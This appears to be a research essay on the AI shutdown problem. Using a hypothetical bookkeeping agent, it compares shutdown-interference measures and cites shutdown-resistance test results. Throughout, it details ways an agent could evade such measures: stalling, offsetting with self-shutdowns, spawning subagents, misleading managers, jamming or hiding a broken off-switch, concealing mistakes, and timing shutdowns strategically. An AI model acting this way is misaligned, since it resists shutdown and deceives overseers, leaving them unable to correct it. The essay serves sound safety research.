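Stalling is harder to avoid with a hard constraint than with a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* rejects hard constraints as a general remedy for side effects, using the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. If the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it can't break the eggs. A large enough reward could outweigh a penalty, but it can't outweigh a constraint that has lexical priority over reward.

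Moral philosophy has a close parallel in MacAskill and Mogensen's *The paralysis argument* (2019). They start from the common view that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to do good. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gets $1, and the roll saves a life if the result is below average but kills someone otherwise. On the common view, rolling would be wrong. They argue that driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble, because it briefly delays other drivers and so changes which children people conceive. Those children will grow up to cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. The common view then seems to imply that people should do as little as possible.

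The shutdown difference doesn't lead to paralysis in quite this way, because effects in opposite directions cancel. If an errand is as likely to cause a shutdown as to avert one, its shutdown difference is zero. A rule applied to each occasion separately would be stricter. Suppose the managers' decision is like the toss of a weighted coin with a 60% chance of shutdown, and anything the agent does causes a new toss. The decision then changes on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of occasions, although the overall chance of shutdown stays at 60%. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way to avoid paralysis is to accept very demanding duties to improve the long-term future, which would give people a strong enough reason to act. This solution isn't available to an agent under lexical priority, because no amount of good work makes up for breaking the limit.

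### Offsetting

The slow agent skips four fifths of its work to keep the chance of shutdown at 0.50. It could get the same chance by doing all the work and then sometimes switching itself off.

To match the idle chance exactly, the agent enters every invoice, which leaves a 0.10 chance that the managers switch it off. If they keep it, it draws a random number and shuts itself down with probability q. The total is 0.60 when

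0.10 + 0.90q = 0.60,

so q = 5/9. In 90 such months, the managers switch the agent off 9 times and keep it 81 times, and it then shuts itself down in 45 of the 81. That makes 54 shutdowns, as many as if it had idled. The managers would have chosen all 54 shutdowns of an idle agent. Here, five shutdowns in six follow a random draw, after the managers have decided to keep the agent.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the total only has to reach 0.50, so q = 4/9 is enough. The table compares this with the other ways of working. The last column is the share of invoices entered multiplied by the average number of months the agent lasts.

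| What the agent does | Monthly chance of shutdown | Share of invoices entered | Total work, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Works slowly | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Works fully, with random shutdowns | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Works fully, with no constraint | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

An agent that maximizes its task therefore prefers offsetting to working slowly. If the task is only one month's invoices, the agent loses nothing by offsetting, because it can finish them before the draw.

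Even on a long job, the agent may lose little by switching itself off. *Low impact agency* reviews an argument that agents can get around some limits on their own power by building subagents, because those limits apply only to what the original agent can do. The shutdown difference likewise covers only one program's shutdowns. The bookkeeping agent could start a second program to keep entering invoices, then switch itself off as often as needed to satisfy the constraint. To prevent this, the designer has to extend the constraint to whatever the agent builds.

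A random draw is the simplest way to bring the total chance of shutdown back to the no-op level, but the agent could also stoke fears about AI while it works, or replace its overseers with a random number generator. A reader who objected to Thornley's theorem imagined that replacement under a rule that keeps the chance of shutdown constant, and a no-op baseline rewards it too. Once the generator triggers shutdown with the same probability as if the agent had done nothing, the agent no longer has to consider how anyone would respond to its work.

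The agent can also do better by choosing its shutdowns selectively instead of at random. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* considers an agent that prefers some outcomes to others while it is on, but has no preference between being on and being off. Such an agent can gain by causing some shutdowns and preventing an equal number of others, which the post calls trammelling. In a commenter's example, the agent starts with a 10% chance of staying on with a good outcome, a 40% chance of staying on with a poor one, and a 50% chance of being shut down. It raises the chance of the good outcome to 40% and lowers the chance of the poor one to 10%, while the chance of shutdown stays at 50%.

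For the bookkeeping agent, the good outcomes might be busy months and the poor ones slack months. Suppose 100 months contain 50 of each.

| | On in busy months | On in slack months | Off in busy months | Off in slack months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers decide | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Agent interferes | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The agent is off for 50 months in both rows, so if the idle chance is also 50%, the shutdown difference is zero in both. Moving from the first row to the second, the agent prevents 30 shutdowns and causes 30 others, which overrides the managers in 60 months out of 100. If a busy month is worth 10 to the task and a slack month 2, the value of the agent's work rises from 180 to 420. The constraint permits this change because the shutdown difference stays at zero, and the higher task value gives the agent a reason to make it.

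A designer can stop much of this by checking each step separately. Once the managers have decided to keep the agent this month, its chance of shutdown under the no-op is zero. The random draw raises it to 5/9, a difference of about +0.56, so the limit forbids the draw. A running total of absolute differences would also catch it. But the agent may be able to put the work and the draw into a single program. If starting that program counts as one action, its shutdown difference is zero. *Low impact agency* describes a similar gap in measures that let an agent choose a whole policy for the next several steps and then compare that policy with inaction over the same period. The agent can offset anything within that period.

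Forbidding all offsetting would go too far, because some of it is just tidying up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* treats closing a door as offsetting the agent's earlier action of opening it. In Lindner and colleagues' fuller version, the agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase.

A baseline that restarts at every step can also prevent an agent from reconnecting an off-switch after a repair. Suppose the managers have a 0.30 chance of wanting to press the switch this month, and they ask the agent to disconnect it briefly for a repair. The restarted baseline then treats the disconnected switch as normal. Reconnecting it raises the chance of shutdown from 0 to 0.30, so the agent can't finish the repair under a two-sided limit of 0.1. A baseline that starts before the repair allows the agent to finish, because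 reconnecting the switch brings the difference back to zero. Leaving it disconnected gives a difference of −0.30, which is outside the limit.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) suggests allowing offsetting and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that people want. An agent that has to save a vase from a conveyor belt would earn reward for as long as the vase stayed whole, so it would have no reason to put the vase back on the belt. A serious drawback for a rule about shutdown, raised by Lindner and colleagues, is that the agent keeps earning reward after it has finished the task, which gives it a new incentive to prevent shutdown.

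### Plans with the same chance of shutdown

Even without offsetting, two very different plans can carry the same chance of shutdown. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, starts from two conditions that seem desirable in an agent that is meant to be indifferent to shutdown:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value for the task.
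- Weak indifference: if one action is better for the task given that shutdown happens, and also better given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever it does to the chance of shutdown.

Audere proves that no agent can meet both conditions in every situation unless its preferences are circular. The proof uses bets on a war between two countries. A commenter restated the example as an AI choosing whether to look dangerous or safe, and whether to start long projects or do work that is easy to interrupt.

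| Action | Chance of staying on | Value if it stays on | Value if shut down | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks dangerous, long projects | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Looks dangerous, interruptible work | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Looks safe, interruptible work | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Looks safe, long projects | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The pure-bets condition implies that an AI that looks dangerous should prefer interruptible work, and an AI that looks safe should prefer long projects. Weak indifference implies that an AI that does interruptible work should prefer to look safe, because this raises both of its conditional values by 0.1. An AI with long projects should prefer to look dangerous for the same reason. Each action in the table is therefore worse than the one below it, and the last is worse than the first.

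A no-op rule under lexical priority has no such circle. It ranks every permitted action above every forbidden one, then orders the actions within each group by their value for the task, so it meets the pure-bets condition but breaks weak indifference. If an idle AI would have a 0.1 chance of staying on, the rule permits only the two options that look dangerous, and the AI picks interruptible work. Looking safe would be better for the task whether or not anyone shut the AI down. Stalling breaks weak indifference in the same way, since a month of honest work is better for the task than idleness whether or not the managers then switch the agent off.

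The theorem implies that an agent can't avoid this kind of loss everywhere without breaking the pure-bets condition somewhere. Audere points out that one of the designs in Soares and colleagues' paper breaks it badly. An agent with that design would accept a bet that makes one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. The theorem doesn't show that a no-op rule is incoherent, and Audere notes that it also doesn't show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable.

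Another commenter proposed that the agent choose between the two actions worth 0.8 by tossing a coin. This mixture is also worth 0.8, and it gives the agent a 0.5 chance of staying on. If the chance would also be 0.5 when the agent does nothing, the mixture has a shutdown difference of zero, although each action moves the chance by 0.4, in opposite directions. The actions offset each other across occasions, so a limit on each action catches this, unlike a limit on the average.

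The commenter who translated the proof then rejected the pure-bets condition, using the example of an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence with nanomedicine. One plan is to run careful studies, cooperate with people and scale up what works. The other is to release a virus that raises intelligence and rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of shutdown is close to zero under both plans. The virus gets results sooner because the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone's worries, so the pure-bets condition favors it.

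A no-op rule does no better. If people would also leave an idle AI running, both plans satisfy the rule and the AI picks the virus. If an idle AI would face a 0.60 chance of shutdown, the rule forbids both. The plans differ mainly in what would happen if something went wrong. Suppose the treatment has a 1% chance of proving harmful. If it did, people would shut the AI down 90% of the time after the careful studies, but never after the virus. This adds only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the careful plan's chance of shutdown, which is less than any workable tolerance.

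### Acting early

The 0.60 chance that the managers switch off an idle agent depends on what they expect of an idle program, and the agent can change those expectations. Suppose it notifies them before the first review that long quiet spells are normal and that they should leave the program running. The chance that they switch off an idle agent at the review then falls to 0.10. The chance for a working agent is also 0.10, so the work that the rule used to forbid now has a shutdown difference of zero.

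Let the notice go out in step one and the review take place in step two.

| Action | Chance of shutdown after it | Chance after the no-op | Shutdown difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the notice, one-step horizon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the notice, two-step inaction rollout | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Enter the invoices in step two, after the notice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Jam the off-switch in step two, after the notice | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

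With a one-step horizon, the notice passes because nobody reviews the agent in step one. A two-step inaction rollout catches it, much as a longer rollout caught the disabled switch in the gridworld. If the notice gets through, the rule permits the agent to jam the off-switch as well as enter invoices, because jamming now has a difference of −0.10, which is within the tolerance. Once the idle chance of shutdown is no higher than the tolerance, the agent can reduce it to zero without breaking the rule.

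The rollout doesn't distinguish an honest notice from a misleading one. If the agent truthfully tells the managers that it is waiting for bank statements, the message may lower the idle chance as much as a misleading one would, and the limit would then forbid it. This is a drawback because managers need such messages to tell a waiting program from a broken one.

An effect the agent sets up can later become the default. In Vika's example, an agent has to drive along a straight road on which a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, an inaction rollout predicts a collision, so the agent gets a penalty even if it plans to stop in time. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on and probably gets one for stopping.

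A two-sided limit also forbids the agent from retracting its notice, because doing so raises the idle chance of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.60, a shutdown difference of +0.50. The rollout that would have stopped the agent from sending the notice also stops it from correcting one it sent by mistake.

The measure misses any effect beyond the horizon. If the first review comes in step three, a two-step rollout contains no shutdown in either future, and the notice scores zero. An agent that knows its horizon therefore has a reason to choose slow methods, such as persuading the firm to review its software less often from next year.

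Lengthening the horizon helps only up to a point. Suppose the notice keeps working, so that an idle agent faces a 0.10 chance of shutdown every month instead of 0.60. Over n months, the shutdown difference is 0.4ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ, which is about −0.67 for three months and −0.28 for a year. At 22 months or more, its magnitude is below 0.1 and the notice passes, just as the deletion of the automatic alert passed with a one-year horizon.

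An agent may also act early by changing itself. A reader commenting on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* expects that an agent penalized for changes in what it could achieve will sometimes accept a small loss to restrict its later capabilities. With a limit on the shutdown difference, the bookkeeping agent might turn off its error checks so that it never has a mistake to report.

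A baseline that starts on the first day prevents most early action, since a notice can't change what would have happened if the agent had never sent one. The idle chance stays at 0.60, and later work has a shutdown difference of −0.50. But comparing against this baseline covers everything the agent has done so far, so it lets the agent offset. Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

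### Changing the limit, the direction and the horizon

Replacing the hard limit with a penalty can prevent complete stalling if the penalty is weak enough for the work to outweigh it. The incentives to offset and to act early remain. The agents that put the vase back on its conveyor belt were under a penalty, and so is the driver in Vika's example.

A one-sided rule forbids an agent only from lowering the chance of shutdown. Under this rule, the agent can work in the open if managers would leave it running even if it were idle. If they would get rid of an idle agent, the agent still has a reason to stall, to offset or to send the notice. The rule also lets the agent reconnect an off-switch and retract a notice.

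The next table shows the effect of a longer horizon. The agent acts in the first month and then idles, as an inaction rollout assumes, with a review at the end of every month.

| Action in the first month | Difference over one month | Difference over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the invoices | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Tells a lie that satisfies the managers for a month | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Sends a notice with a lasting effect | −0.50 | −0.67 |
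| Jams the off-switch for good | −0.60 | −0.94 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the three-month horizon permits the invoices but forbids the notice and the jammed switch. The effect of one month's bookkeeping wears off when the agent stops, but the notice and the jammed switch keep protecting the agent after that. As with judging the work one day at a time, this removes the reason to stall only if the designer sets no limit on the running total, and without that limit the agent may tell a new lie every month.

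None of these changes stops the agent from moving shutdowns from busy months to slack ones. If the rule compares total chances of shutdown, doing so scores zero at any tolerance, in either direction and under any penalty. A different horizon doesn't help if the agent balances the shutdowns it causes against those it prevents within each period. Checking every step separately would catch the agent each time it blocked or triggered the switch. But the agent could avoid this check by installing, in a single action, a script that blocks the switch in busy months and triggers it in slack ones.

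## Other measures of interference, tried on the same cases

A designer who gives up on the no-op can still subtract a different baseline, such as the outcome under an exemplary policy of open and careful bookkeeping. Another option is the outcome without the agent. *Human Control* uses this baseline when it compares how people fare with the agent on to how they would fare with it off. The four measures below don't use the total chance of shutdown. They concern the off-switch, what the agent gives up to avoid shutdown, whether its overseers know enough and get their way, and the agent's reasons.

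The test cases are five things the bookkeeping agent might do: idle, work honestly, mislead a supervisor, hide mistakes, or keep quiet about a loose wire that has disabled the off-switch. The no-op baseline permits all of these except honest work.

### Whether the switch still works

In Nayebi's ranking of five layers, the second protects access to the off-switch. Let u be 1 in any state where an order to stop would turn the agent off, and 0 in any other state. The agent's score is

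U₂ = −|E_b[u] − E_b′[u]|,

where b stands for the agent's beliefs before it acts and b′ for its predicted beliefs afterwards. Because u is always 0 or 1, each average is simply the probability that the switch works. If jamming the switch cuts that probability from 0.99 to 0, the score is −0.99. The best possible score is 0, for leaving the probability as it was.

Switch access ranks second, after deference. The agent earns +1 on deference for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Truthfulness ranks third, followed by the low-impact penalty adapted from attainable utility preservation, and then the task.

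Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict what the overseers will decide. Honest work leaves the switch as it was and scores 0, whether managers would keep an idle agent or get rid of it. An engineer can check the score by testing the switch. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent with all five layers waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The proof doesn't require the overseers to respond rationally.

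An agent can leave the switch working and still persuade people not to use it. Misleading a supervisor scores 0 on switch access. The truthfulness layer penalizes the lie, because it gives +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise. But it scores only the messages the agent sends, so an agent that hides its mistakes without saying anything false still earns +1, as does one that passes on only good news. Deference helps a little, since the agent would have to ask before deleting an error log, but it could still leave the mistake out of its next proposal.

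The loose wire causes a worse problem. If the agent reports it and the managers repair the switch, the probability that the switch works rises from 0 to 0.99. The formula counts changes in both directions, so reporting the wire scores −0.99, as bad as jamming a working switch, while keeping quiet scores 0. Under a strict ordering, the agent would do better to lie if a manager asked whether the switch worked, because switch access outranks truthfulness.

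A designer could count only losses, but then reporting and staying silent would both score 0, and the agent would have no duty to report. Crediting gains would create that duty, but it would also lead the agent to put every tiny improvement to its off switch ahead of the invoices.

Nayebi's ordering isn't quite strict in practice, because it adds the five scores together using very unequal weights. This works because the task's value has an upper limit. For a task worth between −10 and 10, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 can meet the conditions of the proof. With these weights, the lie about the wire would lose 84 points on truthfulness and prevent a loss of only about 43 on switch access, so the agent would tell the truth. But a drop in the switch's reliability from 99% to 98% would lower the switch-access score by only 0.43. A slightly better month's work could outweigh that, unless the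 low-impact layer also penalized the change.

For slower kinds of interference, Nayebi adds a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). If the agent always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). This guarantee is weak, because for a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds it only limits the chance to 99.6%.

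### What the agent gives up to avoid shutdown

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one, regardless of how much they achieve in each. Such an agent can still prefer a better run to a worse one of the same length. Thornley argues that if the agent is competent, it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, a customer with no preference among five ice-cream flavors won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks one.

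Thornley calls this property neutrality. A neutral agent chooses option X over option Y if

- both could end in shutdown at the same set of times,
- X is at least as good as Y given shutdown at each of those times, and
- X is better than Y given shutdown at one or more of them.

Thornley earlier called a similar condition timestep dominance. In the main example, an agent that wants only paperclips can leave its shutdown button alone or block it, and blocking it loses the agent one paperclip at the first step.

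| Action | Chance of running for one step | Paperclips in that case | Chance of running for two steps | Paperclips in that case | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips blocks the button, but a neutral agent leaves it alone because 1 paperclip is better than 0 and 3 are better than 2. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 don't affect the neutral agent's choice.

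Neutrality doesn't settle a choice when each option is better for a different length of time before shutdown. Suppose the agent can add $1 to a user's account now or $3 one step later. If shutdown comes early, the $1 is better, and otherwise the $3 is. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's value for each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2, while waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

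Suppose the bookkeeping agent can enter 500 invoices a month and will run for one month or two. If it works honestly, it enters 500 or 1,000 invoices, and if it idles, it enters none, so a neutral agent works. Working also keeps the agent running, but that doesn't affect its choice. If it spent the time of one invoice misleading a supervisor, the totals would fall to 499 and 999, so a neutral agent doesn't mislead the supervisor. The no-op baseline ranked honest work and this lie the wrong way round, but neutrality ranks them correctly without the designer having to define manipulation.

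Deleting the record of a mistake takes time too, so a neutral agent leaves the record where it is. It also doesn't write to the managers about the mistake or report the loose wire, because it won't spend time to make shutdown more likely or to prevent it. A designer who wants reports and repairs has to make them part of the task. Neutrality would make that easier, because the agent would gain nothing from a repair that only looked finished.

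### Interference that costs nothing extra

Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only if the agent gives something up to resist. Thornley considers an agent that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent spends nothing on blocking the button, so neutrality permits the factory. Thornley replies that this agent would not interfere with a button placed anywhere else. People can therefore install several buttons, and the agent is very unlikely to cover them all by chance.

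Secrecy is harder to deal with. A reader of an earlier version of the proposal imagined a neutral agent that builds a successor in secret. People who knew about the successor would fight it even if they left the original agent running, so the agent benefits from secrecy no matter when it is shut down.

The bookkeeping agent can face a similar choice. Suppose managers who learn of a serious mistake but keep the agent take away half its accounts. If the agent leaves the mistake visible, it enters 500 invoices in a one-month run and 750 in a two-month run. If it deletes the record, it enters 499 and 999. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Neutrality+ favors deletion, because the invoices for the two run lengths add up to 1,498 with deletion and 1,250 without it.

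Thornley's reply to cases like this is that if the agent acts openly and the managers keep it despite seeing the mistake, they are probably lenient and may not take any accounts away. The agent would then expect to enter 1,000 invoices in a two-month run after being open, which is better than 999. This reply has some force, but it makes the agent's honesty depend on its guess about the managers.

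An agent may also learn about itself from staying on. In another of Thornley's examples, if the paperclip agent blocks the button and survives, it learns that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. If the run lasts two steps, blocking is worth 10 and leaving the button alone is worth 3. Neutrality again doesn't settle the choice, and if both lengths count equally, blocking scores higher under Neutrality+, by 10 to 4.

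Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because surviving after a feeble attempt at resistance is even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, and in Thornley's version this raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. People can also make resistance less attractive to the agent, for example by training in an aversion to it, even a patchy one. The argument about feeble attempts assumes that they usually fail, which seems doubtful for a program that could cancel its own shutdown with one command.

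Neutrality has another drawback, which Thornley calls recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still on at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works. Working therefore earns $100 in expectation and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not shutdown comes early. Thornley replies that this agent at least lets people switch it off, and that they can then retrain it to care about not stealing.

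A neutral agent may also move shutdowns from good situations to bad ones, as the bookkeeping agent did with busy and slack months. In Thornley's example, the agent is about to see a coin toss. After tails, it could earn $3 by staying on for one more step, but people will probably shut it down first. After heads, it stays on but earns nothing more. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown after tails. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings given the longer run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those given the shorter run at $2, so a neutral agent builds it if it is free.

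After the toss, by contrast, the agent would not pay to resist, so the problem arises only if it can commit itself in advance. Under Neutrality+, the robot would have to cost more than about $0.42 at the first step to deter the agent. A script that blocks the switch in busy months may cost a bookkeeping program much less than that.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They reduced the reward each time the agent repeated a run length, and kept it from remembering its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose a length at random. In worlds not used in training, two reinforcement-learning agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, each out of 1. A language model scored 0.96 and 1.0 on multiple-choice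 versions of the task.

An agent choosing between two run lengths scores 0.75 for neutrality if it picks one of them about 79% of the time. The scores show that training can make agents choose randomly between run lengths without making them worse at collecting coins. They don't measure whether an agent would refuse to give something up for a lower chance of shutdown, which the bookkeeping cases depend on.

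### Whether overseers know enough and get their way

*Human Control* treats shutdown as an exchange between two parties. The agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then obeys or doesn't. Let U be the value of the result to the person. The paper sets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(shutdown | do request) = 1. If someone asked for shutdown, the agent would certainly shut down.
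- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect a higher U with the agent off than with it on.
- Caution: E[U with the agent off] ≥ 0. People can switch the agent off without ending up worse off than some neutral level.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever the person would do better with the agent off, vigilance means that they ask it to shut down, and obedience means that it does. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent were always off, and caution means that the always-off outcome is worth at least zero to them.

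Obedience handles the loose wire better than any other measure here. It concerns what would happen if someone asked the agent to stop, even if nobody does. Pressing the disconnected switch would have no effect, so an agent that doesn't report the wire and keeps working fails. To pass, it has to report the wire, or watch for a press and shut itself down. It also fails if it ignores an order to stop that reaches the firm's inbox.

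The condition also detects an agent that has exactly the right chance of shutdown for the wrong reasons. In the paper's running example, a chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what would benefit them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down exactly when it should, but the user has no control over it.

For the other cases, suppose a good month of bookkeeping is worth 10 to the firm, an idle agent costs 1 in fees, and having the agent off is worth 0. Honest work passes if the managers always stop the agent when they should. Idling fails because an idle agent is worth −1, so vigilant managers would always switch it off, but in the invoice example they do so only 60% of the time. Entering no invoices while misleading a supervisor also fails, because it makes the managers even less likely to switch the agent off. The action that always satisfies obedience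 and vigilance is the agent shutting itself down, rather than the no-op.

The paper holds that an agent that ensures vigilance and caution can't avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information. By the letter of the definition, this seems too strong. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of months, and carrying on after one costs the firm 30. If the agent hides its mistakes, every month looks the same to the managers, and the average value of leaving it on is

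0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Since the average of 2 is above 0, vigilance doesn't require a request, and concealment passes. If the managers could see the mistakes and stopped the agent each time, the average would be 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the concealment costs the firm 6 a month. Concealment would fail only if the mistakes were bad enough to bring the average below 0, as they would be at a cost of 50 each.

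Caution deals with another loophole, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. Suppose the bookkeeping agent keeps the accounts in a format that nobody else can read, so that switching it off would cost the firm 5. The managers might then reasonably keep an agent that costs them 3. Caution forbids this, so an honest agent also has to keep books that someone else can take over.

*Human Control* concedes that some manipulation remains possible if enough good comes with it. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The conditions also need constant supervision, and they hold only for a particular agent and a particular person. In the earlier example, managers who learned of a serious mistake switched the agent off with a probability of only 0.67, which is a failure of vigilance even if the agent has told them everything.

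The larger difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the person's real values. A designer who could write those down could tell the agent to maximize them, and would have much less need for an off-switch. The paper suggests partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools for detecting lies, and low-impact penalties. It is an open question whether any of these could guarantee vigilance, as the proof requires.

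### How current tests define resistance

Recent tests of language models mostly measure something close to obedience. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, as Thorstad describes it, a model counts as resisting if it still manages to answer the questions that follow the shutdown warning. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts an order to stop into a recorded task and counts postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as resistance.

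Neither definition compares the model with an idle one. In *ShutdownMod*, a reply that neither stops nor does any work counts as "no decision". The researchers insert the shutdown order themselves, regardless of what the model has done so far, so the test estimates P(shutdown | do request) fairly directly. On average, the seven models resisted between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the task set. The test does not measure whether a model's ordinary work affects the chance that anyone gives the order.

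Even obedience can be hard to score. In one set of tasks, in almost a fifth of the replies counted as resistance, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. An agent also has to know who gave the order. When false orders were hidden in files and the models had no way to check them, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32.

### What the agent's reasons are

The forum commenter's test for the money-making AI was whether its reasoning counted a lower chance of shutdown as an advantage. The commenter later extended the test to agents that aim to choose which situations end in shutdown without changing its overall chance.

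The bookkeeping agent passes if it enters invoices because that is its job, and fails if it misleads a supervisor so that it stays on, even if both actions lower the chance of shutdown by the same amount. It also fails if it installs a script to keep itself on in busy months, even if the script leaves the total chance of shutdown unchanged. In the loose-wire case, an agent fails if it says nothing because it thinks "now they can't switch me off", but passes if it never considers whether it can be switched off.

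An agent can deceive people or hide things and still pass the test. For example, it passes if it hides a mistake only to keep a client, even though its managers are left unaware of the mistake. Taken literally, the test would also fail an honest agent that notices good work keeps it running and counts this as a small advantage, even if it would have done the same work anyway.

One way to improve the test is to ask what the agent would do if it treated the chance of a shutdown request as fixed. An honest agent would still enter the invoices, but an agent that was lying only to stay on would have no reason to lie. This version tests whether the effect on shutdown changes the agent's choice, so an agent doesn't fail just for thinking about that effect. *Human Control* describes a similar idea, causal indifference, as a way to design agents.

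The test doesn't answer the objection about the sincere revolutionary who ends up in power. Suppose a company tries many versions of the bookkeeping agent and keeps training the ones that managers don't switch off. The surviving versions may have a habit of writing cheerful reports that leave out mistakes. They don't think about the off-switch, and would write the same reports if they couldn't affect whether they were shut down. The habit exists because it prevented shutdowns, but it passes both forms of the test. To find the cause, researchers would have to study how training selected the agent as well as how the agent reasons.

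An agent's motives are also hard to determine in practice. Biyani and colleagues had another model label the reasons agents gave for not stopping. Some agents put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done, but on one set of coding tasks, 52% of the replies that resisted stopping contained no reason. The researchers caution that the labels don't establish an agent's actual motivation. A test based on reasons therefore can't rely on an agent's own explanations alone.

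### Verdicts by measure and case

In this table, "passes" means that a measure does not flag the action as interference, or that a neutral agent would choose the action. The top row gives the no-op baseline's results for comparison.

| Measure | Idles | Works honestly | Misleads a supervisor | Hides mistakes | Keeps quiet about the wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown difference | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
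| Switch access | Passes | Passes | Passes, but fails on truthfulness | Passes | Passes |
| Neutrality | Fails | Passes | Fails if the lie only prevents shutdown | Depends on what hiding costs and gains | Passes |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution | Fails if idling is costly and managers don't always stop it | Passes if managers are vigilant and can stop it safely | Fails | Passes if the work is worth having on average | Fails |
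| The agent's reasons | Depends on motive | Passes if it would do the same work anyway | Depends on motive | Depends on motive | Depends on motive |
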